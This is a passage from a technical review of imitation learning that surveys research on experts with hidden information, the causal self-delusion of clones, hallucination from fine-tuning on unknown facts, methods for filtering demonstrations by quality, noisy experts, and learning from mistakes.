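| Learner that picks at random every time | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

Held-out error does not reveal this problem, because no policy with the same inputs can predict the expert better than this clone does. One could hide the clone's earlier choices from it, as one might hide the dashboard with the brake light, but it would then play randomly, like the player in the last row, and do no better.

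These recordings contain no losses, so they don't determine what the clone does after one. Suppose instead that the good door wins 90% of the time and the bad one 10%. The recordings then include losses, and the expert opens the same door again after each of them. The best prediction after a loss is therefore to repeat, and the clone still averages 5 wins while the expert averages 9.

The guarantee of Foster and colleagues doesn't apply here because their proof assumes that the environment responds to the clone as it did to the expert after the same visible history. That assumption fails in the original game, where the first door opened always gives a reward when the expert chooses it, but only half the time when the clone does.

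### Conditioning and intervening

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this error self-delusion and illustrate it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. They trace it to the difference between conditioning on an action and intervening. To condition on an action is to treat it as something we observed, and so as evidence about whatever caused it. To intervene is to set the action ourselves, which tells us nothing about its usual causes. If $\theta$ is the paying door and $a$ the door opened first,

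$$P(\theta = a \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\theta = a \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \tfrac12 .$$

The left-hand value is right when the expert opens the door, and the right-hand value is right when the learner does. After a result $o$, each way of updating makes the probability of $\theta$ proportional to a different product:

$$\text{conditioning:}\;\; P(o\mid a,\theta)\times P(a\mid\theta)\times P(\theta) \qquad\qquad \text{intervening:}\;\; P(o\mid a,\theta)\times P(\theta)$$

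Intervening drops the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$, which measures how well the action fits each value of $\theta$, and keeps the evidence from the result. The learner can then draw a value of $\theta$ from the resulting distribution and do what the expert would do if that value were true. In the door game, one loss puts all the probability on the other door, so the learner switches and averages 9.5.

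A second example shows how strong the delusion can be. One of five slot machines pays 75% of the time and the others pay 25%. The expert knows which machine is best but picks it only 60% of the time, and picks each of the others 10% of the time. If a clone conditions on its own actions, choosing machine 3 multiplies the odds that machine 3, rather than any given other machine, is the best by $0.6/0.1 = 6$. A loss multiplies those odds by $0.25/0.75$, or a third, and a win triples them. Choosing a machine and losing therefore doubles its odds, and choosing it and winning multiplies them by 18, so every pull raises the odds of the machine pulled. If the clone instead treated its choice as an intervention, only the outcome would change the odds, and a loss would cut them to a third. Ortega and colleagues show three 20-round runs of each kind. Two of the three conditioning runs settled on a wrong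 machine, while all three intervening runs ended mostly on the best one.

A learner can't get the correct update from ordinary recordings, because they don't reveal $\theta$. Suppose the clone opens door 1 in training where the recorded expert opened door 2. We can't continue with another recording that begins with door 1, because that one comes from a game in which door 1 was the right door. Ortega and colleagues therefore have the learner act while an expert who knows $\theta$ names the right action at each step. After the learner opens the wrong door, the expert names the other one, which teaches the learner to switch. The procedure resembles DAgger, but DAgger was originally designed to handle unfamiliar states, and its advantage shrinks as the clone's predictions become exact. With hidden information, the learner still needs the expert's answers however much data it has and however flexible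 its model is. In practice, it can do without them when its observations identify the task anyway, as a sign over the right door would.

### When recordings are enough

A learner can sometimes imitate an expert who uses facts the learner can't see. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) work out when this is possible for a single decision. In their highway example, the right action depends on the other cars' positions and speeds, which the drone records, and on the tail light, which it doesn't. They choose the numbers so that, given the drone's data, the expert's action looks like a coin flip. A clone that reproduces this coin flip exactly scores 0.5 on average, while the expert scores 1.

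Their criterion requires a causal diagram, a drawing with arrows from causes to effects. Let $X$ be the action and $Y$ the outcome, and delete the arrows that leave $X$. Imitation is guaranteed to work if and only if some set $Z$ of the learner's inputs makes $X$ and $Y$ independent in the remaining diagram. In other words, once we know $Z$, the expert's action must be related to the outcome only through its own effect. The learner should then copy how often the expert takes each action given $Z$. The condition holds, and ordinary cloning is valid, if the learner sees everything that influenced the expert. It also holds if the tail light influences the driver but has no other effect on the outcome.

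Extra inputs can make a clone worse here, even with unlimited data. In a variant of the highway example, the drone also records the braking of a car in the left lane. That car responds to the same tail light and to the weather, and the weather also affects the outcome. The expert's actions did not depend on the weather, but a clone that uses the other car's braking acts differently in different weather. In a simulation, the distance between the probability distributions of the clone's and the expert's outcomes was 0.2937 with this input and 0.0018 without it.

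When the criterion fails, the recorded probabilities may still allow imitation, for example if the recordings include an intermediate result through which the action has all its effect. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) extends the analysis to influences that are present only in some contexts. All these results depend on a correct causal diagram.

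Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, study long tasks in which exact imitation is impossible and ask how close a learner can get. Their example is an airline analyst who sets profit margins using knowledge of seasonal demand that the dataset lacks. The recorded price also includes fluctuating operating costs, which the analyst didn't know when setting the margin. The learner should infer the season from the price history, but it should not copy the cost fluctuations as if they were decisions. In symbols, the recorded action is

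$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^\varepsilon_t ,$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $u^o_t$ is what only the expert knows, and $u^\varepsilon_t$ is noise that nobody knew. Cloning with the full history $h_t$ fails because recent prices contain clues to the current noise. Shao and colleagues assume that noise more than $k$ steps old is unrelated to the current noise, and they look for a policy $\pi$ that satisfies

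$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t - \pi(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\big] = 0 .$$

The older history $h_{t-k}$ contains information about the season but not about the current noise, so the noise averages out. To solve the equation, the method trains a model to generate the last $k$ steps from the older history, then fits the policy to these generated histories.

In a simulated ticket market with 40 recordings of 500 steps each, ordinary cloning did about as badly as a random policy, whether or not it used the history. A method that removed the noise but ignored the season did better, and the new method came closest to the expert. Its advantage disappeared when the noise lasted 20 steps, because history that old contains little information about current demand. The new method also requires that the noise be added to the action and that the user know an upper limit for $k$.

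Shao and colleagues prove that the learner's shortfall is at most $T^2(c\,\varepsilon\,\nu + 2\delta)$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the learning error, $c$ and $\nu$ describe the noise and how weakly the older history predicts recent events, and $\delta$ measures how much of the expert's private knowledge the history fails to reveal. More data can reduce $\varepsilon$ but not $\delta$. In the door game, $\delta$ is one half at the first opening, so the $\delta$ term alone adds 100 to the bound, although the game is worth only 10 points. The bound is useful only if the history reveals the expert's knowledge almost from the start.

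### Copying an expert who sees everything

Robotics engineers often deliberately give the expert information that the learner won't have. In a simulator, they train an expert that receives the exact position and speed of every joint, which are much easier to learn from than images. They then train a learner to copy the expert using only camera images. This is called privileged-expert distillation.

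In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) compared cloning with DAgger on three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid. The learner received the last three images. Cloning was competitive on the walker but fell short on the dog and the humanoid. On all three, DAgger beat both cloning and reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from images by trial and error.

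Song and colleagues then varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps. To make the results comparable, they kept the total reward of a run between 0 and 1 and divided each learner's shortfall by its average error in predicting the expert's actions. The resulting shortfall grew strongly with the horizon for cloning and more weakly for DAgger, probably because DAgger had learned to recover from mistakes. Foster and colleagues had found little such growth in similar tasks when the learner could represent the expert. Song and colleagues therefore suspect that misspecification, rather than too little data, is the main reason cloning gets worse on longer tasks. This evidence is indirect because it compares results from two papers, and only one group's learners had to interpret images. Self-delusion is an unlikely explanation because the learners in the horizon test didn't receive their own past actions,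 although successive images show some of the movement.

The loss from missing information can grow over time or stay bounded, depending on how predictable the world is. Song and colleagues analyze a model in which each observation has a small probability $\delta$ of being misleading. If every action has a fixed effect, a few clear observations soon reveal the body's state, and the unavoidable loss stays proportional to $\delta$ however many steps the learner takes. If the state keeps changing at random, old observations become less useful, and the mismatch with the expert over $T$ steps can grow in proportion to $\delta T$ until it reaches its maximum. With $\delta$ at 1%, the chance of at least one misleading observation in 100 steps is 63%.

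Experiments with random noise in the humanoid's motors supported this. Giving DAgger more past images did not help, and reinforcement learning overtook it at higher noise levels. At a noise level of 0.2, learners did better copying experts trained under stronger noise than experts trained at 0.2, by a lot on the humanoid and by a little on the dog. The actions of the experts trained under stronger noise were easier to predict from images. Their advantage disappeared when there was no motor noise.

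A fully informed expert also has no reason to look for information. If the door game let players give up a tenth of a point to look behind a door, the expert would never do it or recommend it when asked. So neither cloning nor DAgger would teach the learner to look, even though looking first would bring its average score to 9.9.

### Writers who know more than the model

The same problem arises when a language model learns from people who know facts it doesn't. In *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, Leo Gao (2021) argued that a model becomes overconfident when it copies a demonstrator who knows more than it does, and underconfident when the demonstrator knows less.

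For example, suppose a writer answers 95% of questions and says "I don't know" to the other 5%. A model trained to imitate the writer knows the answers to 60%, and what it knows is unrelated to what the writer knows. The model then predicts the writer best by answering 95% of the time, whether or not it knows the answer. On 100 new questions, it answers 57 that it knows and 38 that it doesn't, all in the writer's confident tone. In reality, both tend not to know the answers to obscure questions, so a few more of the questions the model declines would be ones it can't answer, but it would still decline only about 5% of the time. A better-informed writer would decline even less, so choosing writers for their knowledge makes the problem worse.

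John Schulman of OpenAI made a similar argument in 2023, as The Decoder reported. If the training data includes a question about the title of the *Star Wars* spin-off about Han Solo, and the model has never encountered the film *Solo*, the correct answer teaches it to produce a title it has no basis for. Incorrect training answers can teach it to withhold information it has learned. The people who write the answers usually can't tell whether the model has learned the relevant information.

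Once the model has made such a statement, self-delusion can cause further errors. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant's ordering assistant that offers cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos, and then offers cheeseburgers again. The assistant treats its own earlier sentences as though someone who knew the menu had written them.

### Fine-tuning on new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how fine-tuning on unknown facts affects a model, using short questions such as where a town is. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S model each question many times and labeled a fact unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

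The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. With longer training, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts the model had learned. A copy trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 95.6% of the questions the original model reliably answered at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the training data, which Gekhman and colleagues took as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving ungrounded answers.

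They also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". With half the training questions unknown and early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. With the original answers, it answered every question and got 43.0% right. Out of 100 questions, the relabeling reduced correct answers from 43 to about 36 and wrong ones from 57 to about 22. After 50 passes through the training data, the model trained on the relabeled data was just as accurate on the questions it answered as it was with early stopping.

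Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested whether a learned habit of answering without knowledge explains the lost accuracy. They taught models which country each invented place belongs to. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, which combines Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. If the habit explains the loss, both kinds of name should do equal harm. With a million new facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on known facts by 39 points. The codes never reduced it by more than 4 points, although the models learned them completely. With 10,000 facts, names that were partly code did an intermediate amount of harm. New facts seem to overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar way. This could also explain why the damage spread to other kinds of question in the earlier study, since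 those questions also contained ordinary names.

The remedy Kaplan and colleagues tested fits this explanation. During fine-tuning, they penalized the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. Accuracy on known facts then fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Other work also points to forgetting. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on new individuals rapidly damages a model's knowledge of old ones, and that mixing in old facts helps only partly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that adding a few known facts late in training reduces the harm.

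These tests mostly measure whether a model loses facts it once knew. Gao and Schulman were concerned with questions whose answers the model never knew, and the evidence supports them better on those questions. According to Gekhman and colleagues, a 2024 study by Kang and others found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the training responses to questions they didn't know. The "I don't know" experiment is consistent with this, since changing those training responses changed when the model declined to answer.

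Confident errors may also have causes other than imitation. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues from theory that the initial training on general text already encourages them, and that later training makes them worse by penalizing "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer, so that a guess with even a small chance of being right is better than admitting ignorance. Both explanations can be true, but Vempala's calls for changing how training scores answers, while Gao's and Schulman's call for demonstrations that match what the model knows. Finding out what the model knows takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues needed 170 model runs per question, more than 15 million in all, for questions with one short correct answer.

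## What filtering demonstrations by quality achieves

Gao's and Schulman's arguments concern what a demonstrator knows. Builders more often filter demonstrations because some of them are bad. Operators differ in skill, scripted controllers sometimes fail, and a clone copies bad demonstrations along with good ones. A larger dataset does not necessarily make up for this. DROID, one of the largest robot datasets, has 76,000 demonstrations from 13 institutions. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the builders of OpenVLA, a general-purpose robot policy, sharply reduced DROID's weight in training because the data hurt performance.

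A successful demonstration can still be a bad one to copy. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) describes people teaching a robot to put a spoon in a rack. Some pick the spoon up by the edge of its bowl, which works for a person but often makes the robot drop it. Even experts have trouble spotting such demonstrations.

### Scoring the operator, the result and the motion

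The simplest way to filter demonstrations is to rate the operators and keep only the best ones' work. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, tested this on two simulated tasks, placing a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. They used two datasets, one from RoboMimic, a standard benchmark, and one from 15 lay users. Each had 300 demonstrations per task, labeled by operator skill. Training on only the better-labeled half raised average success from about 25% to 50% on the lay users' data, but only from 91% to 93% on RoboMimic. In one RoboMimic test with the nut, success was 87% with all the data and 85% with the better half.

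Filtering by result keeps the runs that reached the goal. This is easy when a program can check the outcome, but it can't distinguish between successful runs. Sojib and colleagues therefore propose scoring the motion, which requires neither labels nor a trained policy. They split the path of the robot's gripper into slow and fast oscillations with a Fourier transform, add up the power at all frequencies, and discard the demonstrations with the highest totals. They reason that novices make many abrupt corrections, which add power at high frequencies.

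Across both datasets, keeping the half of the demonstrations ranked best by this score raised average success from 58% to 74%, slightly above the 72% achieved with the skill labels. Ranking a dataset took about ten seconds. In a test on a real robot, five older adults demonstrated how to open a microwave. Fine-tuning a general robot policy on the best 60% of each person's demonstrations gave an average success rate of 38%, compared with 15% when using all the demonstrations.

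It is doubtful that the score measures smoothness, however. By a standard identity, Parseval's theorem, the total power of a demonstration with $T$ recorded positions $x_t$ is

$$\sum_{k}|X_k|^2 = T\sum_{t=1}^{T}|x_t|^2 ,$$

where $X_k$ is the component at frequency $k$. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the order of the positions, so a jerky path and a smooth path through the same points get the same score. Unless the code also corrects for length, the score mostly favors short demonstrations. The lay users' demonstrations were longer, so the gains may show that duration is a good guide to skill. Sojib and colleagues compared their score with path length and jerk, but not with duration.

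### Mutual information

Hejna and colleagues score demonstrations by how well the state predicts the action. Their method, DemInf, estimates the mutual information between states $S$ and actions $A$:

$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A\mid S).$$

$H(A)$ is the unpredictability of the actions overall, and $H(A\mid S)$ is what remains once we know the state. Suppose an operator uses four commands equally often, so $H(A)$ is 2 bits. If the state always determines the command, the mutual information is 2 bits. If the operator is equally likely to choose either of two commands in every state, it is 1 bit. An operator who always issues the same command is perfectly predictable but scores 0, because the actions don't depend on the state.

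When $H(A\mid S)$, the entropy of the expert's actions given the state, is low, the actions can't depend much on facts hidden from the learner. Filtering for low $H(A\mid S)$ may therefore remove some demonstrations that rely on hidden information.

To estimate the score from a few hundred demonstrations, DemInf compresses states and short sequences of actions into a few numbers each. For each step, it finds the distance within which several other steps are similar in both state and action. It then counts the steps within that distance in state alone, and those within it in action alone. The score is lower when many steps match in state alone, because people acted differently in similar situations, or when many match in action alone, because the action is common whatever the situation.

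DemInf averages these values over a whole demonstration because filtering single steps would remove necessary ones. In good demonstrations of the nut task, the score was lowest around the grasp, because it is hard to predict exactly when a person will close the gripper. However, averaging can favor demonstrations in which the robot pauses for a long time, since pauses are easy to predict.

On RoboMimic tasks with camera images, filtering demonstrations by their DemInf score raised the success rate by more than 10 points on the can task, and DemInf was the only score tested that beat using all the data on the nut task. When a real robot had to put a pen in a cup, using all the data worked slightly better than filtering with DemInf, even though the operators had deliberately made mistakes in half of the demonstrations. Training on a random half of the data worked much worse than training on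 the half selected with DemInf. Hejna and colleagues suggest that this harder task required more data for learning to interpret images, even if some of the actions were poor.

### Scores based on the learner's own runs

A learner's rollouts can show which demonstrated strategies it is able to reproduce. Chen and colleagues use rollouts to filter demonstrations in a method called Demo-SCORE. They train a policy on all the demonstrations and run it at several points during training. They then train several small classifiers, each on rollouts from a different point, to predict from the robot's state whether a run will succeed. They keep the classifier that best predicts the outcomes of rollouts from the end of training, apply it to every state in each demonstration, and discard the demonstrations whose average predicted chance of success is below a threshold.

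All the demonstrations in these tests had succeeded, so filtering out failures would have removed none. In simulation, Demo-SCORE raised success rates by 15 to 35 percentage points. On the nut task, it raised the average success rate across six mixtures of human and scripted demonstrations from 79.9% to 94.4%. Training on all the demonstrations plus the learner's successful rollouts, which uses the same practice runs, reached 88.2%. Demo-SCORE reached 92.0% with fewer than 100 rollouts in total. Without the check on later rollouts, it reached 88.5%.

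Filtering produced gains of 15 to 40 points on four tasks with a real two-armed robot, measured over 30 attempts per policy. The filter removed demonstrations in which the person approached a strawberry from above or gripped a marker by the edge of its cap. In a longer task, filling a cup with jellybeans, the rate of complete success rose from 0 to 20%.

A classifier of this kind only finds states that go along with failure, which may not be its cause. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, instead estimate how the policy's success would change if one demonstration counted for more in training. For a demonstration $\xi$, their score is

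$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

$R(\tau)$ is $1$ if the rollout $\tau$ succeeded and $-1$ if it failed. The inner term $\psi$ estimates how much the log-probability of the action $a'$ that the policy took in state $s'$ would rise if the demonstrated pair $(s,a)$ had more weight in training. A demonstration therefore scores well if training on it makes the actions in successful rollouts more likely, and badly if it makes the actions in failed rollouts more likely. Agia and colleagues compute $\psi$ from gradients, so they don't have to retrain the policy for each demonstration.

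In one test, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf. The right motion depended on whether another book lay on top, but in the demonstrations the motion was also correlated with the background color. This is a case of causal confusion. The policy trained on all the demonstrations succeeded 44% of the time, and success rose to 84% after CUPID removed half of them. Demo-SCORE seemed to attribute the failures to the stacked book, which was present in them, instead of the background.

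In another test, most demonstrations slid a box under a shelf, while the rest picked it up and moved it. The researchers then changed the box's weight distribution, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always failed, so Demo-SCORE had no successes to learn from. CUPID could still trace the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and the retrained policy succeeded in 84 to 88% of attempts. The rollouts used the altered box, so they provided information about the test conditions that the demonstrations did not contain.

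The QoQ method in *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses a related calculation, but mainly measures how a demonstration affects prediction error on a small set of known good demonstrations. It compares each step's gradient with the gradient of every step in the good set and uses the highest similarity as the step's score. The maximum works better than an average because a step that teaches grasping needn't resemble one that teaches reaching. In a simulated can task where half of the 200 demonstrations had failed, a policy trained on QoQ's selection succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best competing method.

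That result is weak evidence of how well QoQ ranks successful demonstrations. Of the recorded steps it kept, 99.4% came from successful runs, so keeping only the successful runs would have produced nearly the same dataset. A test with no failed demonstrations is more informative. The robot had to move a banana, while its training data showed people moving other objects. Trained on the half of the data that QoQ selected, it succeeded 93.3% of the time, well above its success rate when trained on all the data.

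### When removing data does not help

The benefit of filtering depends on the task. Agia and colleagues found that policies for a difficult two-armed task did best with less than a third of the original 300 demonstrations. Lifting a cube needed only about 15% of the data, but on the nut task, removing almost any demonstration reduced success. The researchers suggest that poor demonstrations do the most harm in precise, complicated tasks, but the nut task also requires precision, so this can't be the whole explanation.

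Demonstrations that people rate higher do not always train better policies. DemInf selected datasets with higher human quality ratings than CUPID did, but the policies trained on CUPID's selections performed as well or better. Adding a general quality measure to CUPID helped on a knot-tying task, where some demonstrations were clumsy. It hurt in the book and box tests, where the measure rated the more varied motions lower even though the robot needed them.

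The published comparisons don't establish which score is best. Each score tends to perform best in the paper that introduces it. Agia and colleagues found Demo-SCORE relatively ineffective on the RoboMimic tasks, and Sojib and colleagues found that filtering by CUPID lowered average success from 58% to 53%. The tests also removed different amounts of data. Sojib and colleagues always removed half in their simulated tests, which would be too much for a task where nearly every demonstration is useful.

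### Scores that miss harmful errors

Comparing quality scores fairly requires knowing which demonstrations are bad. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) damaged 40% of the demonstrations of a simulated robot carrying an object to a goal. Some had small disturbances, such as shaky movements. In a separate experiment, the robot opened its gripper partway and dropped the object. Bedi then tested seven scores, training every policy on 150 demonstrations to keep the amount of data equal.

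The table shows results for the dropped object. Detection is the probability that a score ranks a random clean demonstration above a random damaged one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Filter | Detection | Policy success |
|---|---|---|
| Clean demonstrations only | – | 62.7% |
| Similarity to nearest neighbors | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Similarity to the average path | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| No filter | – | 36.0% |
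| Isolation forest (finds unusual actions) | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Smoothness | 0.24 | 27.3% |

The smoothness score usually gave higher ratings to the damaged demonstrations. None of the scores based only on actions helped, and even the best filter recovered less than half of the lost performance. The isolation forest was useless here, but for the small disturbances it had a detection score of 0.97, and filtering by it restored nearly all the lost success.

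Bedi attributes the contrast to the clone averaging over its demonstrations. Trembling pushes the arm in different directions, so it largely cancels out. Opening the gripper while carrying an object is the same mistake in the same part of the task every time, so more such demonstrations reinforce it. This is plausible, though the small disturbances did not cancel out completely, since success was 55.3% without a filter and 72.0% with clean data. Some of those demonstrations were also cut in half, which is not a random error. Bedi chose the two kinds of damage partly to separate scores based on actions from scores based on states. The exact success rates are uncertain because each condition had only three training runs.

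A second audit, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026), used a more realistic simulator and found an error in how researchers might test such scores. Successful demonstrations ended after about 325 steps, while those with a dropped object ran to the limit of 500. Five scores appeared to separate the two kinds perfectly, but they were mostly measuring duration. When Bedi cut all the recordings to the same length, the scores' detection performance fell to between 0.44 and 0.76.

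The filter that best detected damaged demonstrations did not produce the best policy. It used the time when the gripper first opened and scored 0.80 for detection, but its policy succeeded 13.3% of the time. Filtering by similarity to the average clean path scored 0.64, and its policy succeeded 90.0% of the time. These figures need caution because only 16 of the 80 demonstrations were clean and every filter kept 60. Even a perfect filter would have kept 44 damaged demonstrations, reducing their share only from 80% to 73%. That seems too small a change to explain the rise from 3.3% success without a filter to 90%.

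The training itself may have been unstable. *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (Bedi, 2026) used the same type of damage on three tasks. On one of them, five training runs with the same filter produced policies with success rates of 90, 3, 0, 97 and 100%. Bedi had expected that scoring each phase of the task separately, with whichever measure worked best for that phase, would help, but this was never the best approach. The error occurred only while the robot was lifting the object, so averaging over four phases mixed one useful ranking with three that contained no information about the error.

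### Why random errors matter more on long tasks

Random errors may cancel out within a single state, but in a long task they also change which states the expert visits. Sriraman and colleagues model an expert who acts correctly with probability $1-\eta$ at each step and otherwise follows some source of noise:

$$\pi^*_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu .$$

The learner's aim is to match the error-free expert $\pi^*$, although it only has recordings of $\pi^*_\eta$. If every noisy choice is an error, the share of flawless demonstrations is $(1-\eta)^T$. With an error rate of 2%, it shrinks quickly:

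| Decisions in the task | Flawless demonstrations | Recordings needed for one flawless run, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 1.2 |
| 50 | 36% | 2.7 |
| 100 | 13% | 7.5 |
| 500 | 0.004% | about 24,000 |

Suppose that after any mistake the rest of the run reveals nothing about the correct way to continue. Only runs that are flawless up to the last step can then teach the learner what to do there. Sriraman and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. For a deterministic expert, cloning needs a number of demonstrations of order

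$$n \approx \frac{\log|\Pi|}{\Delta\,(1-\eta)^{T+2}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the allowed distance between the clone's runs and those of the error-free expert. In the worst case, no other method that uses only the recordings avoids the exponential growth, even if it knows exactly how the noise works. When $\eta$ is 0, the formula reduces to the horizon-free guarantee of Foster and colleagues.

Even a builder who could recognize flawless runs would need to filter about 24,000 recordings of a 500-step task to find one.

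If the learner can ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches, it doesn't have to wait for a recording that happened to get that far. Each answer is right 98% of the time, so if the errors are independent, the majority of three answers is wrong at most 0.12% of the time. By following the majority, a learner that has stayed on the correct path so far almost always takes the correct action and reaches the next state on the path.

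When the error-free expert is deterministic, Sriraman and colleagues give a method whose guarantee doesn't depend on the horizon, even if the learner doesn't know the noise. If the noise occurs at a rate of at most $\alpha$ and never gives any single action a probability above $\rho$, the number of rounds grows in proportion to $1/(1-\alpha(1+\rho))^2$. With 20% noise spread evenly over seven actions, the method needs about 1.7 times as many rounds as it would without noise. If the noise always produces the same wrong action, $\rho$ is 1, and the guarantee holds only when $\alpha$ is below one half. This fits Bedi's explanation that scattered errors are easier to overcome than consistent ones.

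### Arithmetic and word problems

To test the theory, Sriraman and colleagues trained small transformers to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing the running total after each number. They replaced the expert's digit with a random one 20% of the time, and after the first wrong total they made all later digits random. A random digit is sometimes correct, so the chance of an error at each step was about 17%, and only about 0.3% of the expert's runs had no errors.

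With a clean expert, most methods learned the task, and cloning was fastest. With the noisy expert, cloning learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions. Standard on-policy distillation, in which the expert assesses the learner's own output, failed too. Two variants in which the learner always writes its most likely digit when generating a run, instead of sampling one, reached perfect accuracy. Sampling causes extra mistakes, and after a mistake in this task the expert's advice is useless.

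The other test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The expert was a version of Google's Gemma 3 with a billion parameters, and the learner was a version with 270 million. The researchers made the expert noisy by raising its sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely. The expert solved 59.9% of the problems at a temperature of 1 and none at 4. With the clean expert, all the interactive methods clearly beat cloning. With the noisy one, only one of the two new variants learned to solve any problems.

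The successful variant received the expert's probabilities for tokens the learner proposed. These probabilities can be useful even when the expert's own sampled text is nonsense, but a human expert could not supply them. The arithmetic test is more relevant to human experts because one of its two successful variants needed only the expert's sampled answers. That task was designed so that a single error ruined the rest of the run. But people repairing a program often notice and correct their mistakes, and their recordings remain informative.

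### Clones that outperform their demonstrators

A clone can be better than everyone it copies if their errors are scattered. Suppose that in some position each of many players finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six worse moves, each with a probability of 10%. A clone that learns these probabilities and samples from them plays as well as the average player. A clone that always picks the most likely move finds the best move every time, because it in effect takes a vote among the players. But if 60% of the players make the same mistake, this clone makes it every time.

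Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained transformers on records of online games, limiting each training set to players below a certain rating. When the models almost always chose their most likely move, those trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a level of about 1,500. A 500-point lead over an opponent corresponds to an expected score of about 95% of the available points. The models lost their advantage over the players they were trained on when they sampled their moves more freely.

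This is consistent with the exponential result for noisy experts. Chess players keep trying to win after a bad move, so the rest of the game still contains useful examples. The vote also works only when the training data contain enough similar positions for the errors to cancel out.

A chess model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to less variety in those players' moves, which leaves fewer differing errors for a majority vote to correct. Keeping only a few similar experts could therefore raise the average quality of the demonstrations but make it harder for the clone to outperform those experts.

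## What filtering by quality removes or distorts

A demonstration can score well because the demonstrator was skilled, but also because nothing went wrong, a risk happened to pay off, or the task was easy. A filter that keeps the highest-scoring demonstrations selects for all of these, but a clone can copy only the skill.

### Examples of recovery

Recordings of a competent driver gave ALVINN no examples of recovery, and keeping only the best demonstrators can create the same gap. Suppose we train one clone on recordings of many drivers and another on only the tidiest of them. When the first clone is in its lane, it drifts out on 2% of steps. Once outside, it gets back with a probability of 50% per step, because the recordings show how. The second clone drifts out on only 1% of steps, but it has seen almost no recoveries and gets back with a probability of 2% per step. Over a long drive,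 the share of time that a clone spends outside its lane is

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}}{p_{\text{out}}+p_{\text{back}}},$$

which is about 4% for the first clone and 33% for the second. Yet on held-out recordings of tidy driving, the second clone has half the error of the first, because those recordings test only $p_{\text{out}}$.

*Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a computer's command line, notes that training data contains too few failed installations, version conflicts and dead-end repairs. Keeping only successful runs can remove the examples from which an agent would learn to diagnose a problem. In the robotics study *From virtual demonstration to real-world manipulation using LSTM and MDN* (2016), demonstrators missed grasps, bumped the robot's arm into shelves and dropped objects, then tried again. The researchers kept every recording, including those in which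 the demonstrator never finished the task, and saw the trained robot correct its own mistakes.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled comparison using a program that writes grade-school math problems with step-by-step solutions. Each sentence of a solution computes one quantity from others already known. In the altered solutions, a sentence could start to compute a quantity too early, before the quantities it depended on were known. A marker meaning "go back" and a correct sentence then followed. They trained language models from scratch on either clean or altered solutions, using the same total number of tokens, so the models given altered solutions were trained on fewer problems.

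The training problems needed at most 15 operations. On test problems that needed 23, the model trained on clean solutions got 78% right. Accuracy rose to 92% when each step in the training data had a 20% chance of a mistake, and to 94% when the chance was 50%. Training on mistakes did not make the models error-prone. At the 20% rate, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, and including the wrong steps in the training loss made little difference. As in the chess experiment, the mistakes are scattered, so the most likely next step is still a correct one.

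Detecting mistakes was much easier than correcting them. Ye and colleagues used the internal states of the model trained on clean solutions to build a detector that was about 99% accurate. Making the model rewrite every sentence the detector flagged raised the model's accuracy only from 78% to about 80%. They later tried to teach the model to correct mistakes by fine-tuning a small number of extra parameters on solutions with corrections, but this worked much less well than training on such solutions from the start. Fine-tuning the whole model worked, but took about as much training as starting over.

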